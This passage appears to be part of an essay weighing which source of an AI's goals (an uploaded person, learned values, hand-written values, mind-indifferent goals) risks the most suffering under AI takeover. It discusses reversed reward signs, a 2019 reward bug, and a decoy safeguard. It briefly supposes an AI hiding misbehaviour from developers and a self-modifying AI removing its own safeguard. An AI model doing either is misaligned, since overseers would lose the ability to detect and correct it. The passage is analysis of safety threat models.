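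His critics in *human takeover might be worse than ai takeover*, an online discussion of the essay, mostly worry about extinction. One argued that an AI takeover is much more likely to kill everyone, and that extinction is permanent, whereas life under a tyrant could improve. Another commenter doubted that tyrants are much safer, and thought Hitler might well have killed more than 95% of humanity if he could have replaced anyone he wanted with machines.

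Several critics also argued that Davidson is right only if it is easy to give an AI good values. Developers increasingly train AI systems by rewarding success at tasks, which can produce goals that nobody intended. Davidson accepts part of this. He expects future training to encourage drives such as finishing on time and using resources well. These could lead an AI to waste much of the future, though that is still very different from filling it with victims.

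But an AI trained on human writing is not completely alien either. One commenter expected AI agents to behave like people in many ways if they faced human incentives. Language models already accept losses in games to punish each other, sometimes for no clear reason. Davidson's comparison favours AI most strongly if the AI has learned little human vengefulness, or if training has reliably suppressed it.

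### Writing the values down

Designers who write an AI's values by hand can leave revenge out, without having to locate it in a brain or exclude it from millions of people's wishes. Other people can also read the list of values before anyone runs the system, which they can't do with the values in a scanned brain.

But people who write an AI's values by hand might include revenge, as lawmakers have done in criminal codes for thousands of years, and might think of it as justice. The rule "Give every criminal the punishment he deserves" sets no upper limit on punishment, though it sounds moderate. An AI that could run prisoners' minds at enormous speed would need such a limit.

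People who write an AI's values by hand might also leave out compassion. If they told an AI to keep as many people alive as possible but forgot to mention pain, it might keep billions of people alive in misery, even though nobody involved was cruel. Those people would be worse off than if the AI had been told to make paperclips and had killed everyone in the process.

People who write an AI's values by hand also tend to share the blind spots of their time. In Victorian London, some people opposed giving women anaesthetics during childbirth because the drugs might cause improper dreams. If they had written an AI's values, they might have ranked propriety above the relief of pain. People writing those values today might protect every human being and forget about digital minds.

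One commenter on Habryka's essay pointed out that AI companies mix written values with learned ones, using written principles to adjust a model that has already learned from human writing. If those principles include justice, the model's idea of justice will come largely from what people have written about it, much of which is about punishment. One of Davidson's critics argued that a kind chatbot is a character the model plays, and that the same model can play cruel ones. Training such a model on written principles leaves the vengefulness it has learned in place and only teaches it not to act on it.

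### A reversed sign

A programmer can also do great harm by getting one sign wrong in an AI's goal. A paperclip AI with its goal reversed would get rid of paperclips, but an AI meant to increase people's welfare would instead try to make them miserable, and would have a reason to keep them alive. The more fully the original goal described what people care about, the more information the reversed AI would have about how to hurt them.

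A mistake like this happened at OpenAI in 2019. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues report that a bug reversed the reward they were using to train a language model. Reversing the reward would normally have produced gibberish, but the bug also reversed a penalty that kept the model's writing close to ordinary English, so the text remained fluent. The researchers had told human raters to give very low scores to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep during the training and noticed the problem only after it had finished.

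That model's reward came from human ratings, so sign errors can also occur when values are learned. Armstrong and Mindermann's work suggests that a system inferring what people want could conclude the opposite even without a bug, because a reward function and its opposite can explain the same behaviour equally well. But the accident is only weak evidence about more powerful systems. Developers would usually notice if a model began to do the opposite of what they wanted, unless it hid this from them or became powerful before they checked.

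Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk* recommends designing an AI so that no small error could make it cause something worse than extinction. One possible safeguard is to add a harmless decoy to the AI's goals, by having it treat someone writing a certain string of characters on paper as the worst possible event. If an error then reversed the AI's goals, it would fill the universe with pieces of paper instead of tortured people. The decoy would also help against blackmail, since anyone who wanted to threaten the AI would threaten to write the string. But the article predicts that an AI able to modify itself would remove the decoy, because the AI would consider the paper a catastrophe, and people would have a reason to produce it only if the AI cared about it.

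It may be safer to give the first powerful systems narrow tasks that don't require a detailed description of human welfare. A system asked only to design better batteries might still cause a disaster, but if its goal were reversed, it would try to design bad batteries rather than try to hurt people.

### Which source of goals is worse

No source of goals is worst on every assumption.

| Source of goals | How it could cause great suffering | When it looks worst |
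|---|---|---|
| One uploaded person | Sadism, revenge or callousness | The person is malevolent and nobody can stop them |
| Values learned from many people | Widespread vengefulness, or a near miss | Reflection leaves cruel wishes in place and no rule excludes them |
| Hand-written values about welfare | Vengeful authors, missing compassion or a reversed sign | Nobody can correct the system once it is running |
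| Hand-written goals that ignore minds | Suffering workers or simulations | Extinction is the main worry, or by-products are very common |

Suffering that an AI causes as a by-product can match the expected suffering from deliberate cruelty. Suppose there is a 1% chance that goals taken from people lead an AI to spend a tenth of the universe's resources on torture, which averages out to 0.1% of all resources. An indifferent AI certain to spend 0.1% of those resources on workers and simulations that suffered just as badly would cause the same amount of suffering on average. If the indifferent AI's factories contained almost no minds, as Tomasik suspects, it would cause far less.

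The indifferent AI would probably also kill everyone, so someone who cares mainly about keeping a good future possible can reasonably prefer human goals, as Habryka does. But someone who gives extreme suffering enough weight can reasonably prefer goals that ignore minds. The danger of hand-written values depends largely on whether people can still add what they forgot, such as compassion, after the AI starts to act. If they can't, a nearly complete list of human values may be more dangerous than one that never mentions people.
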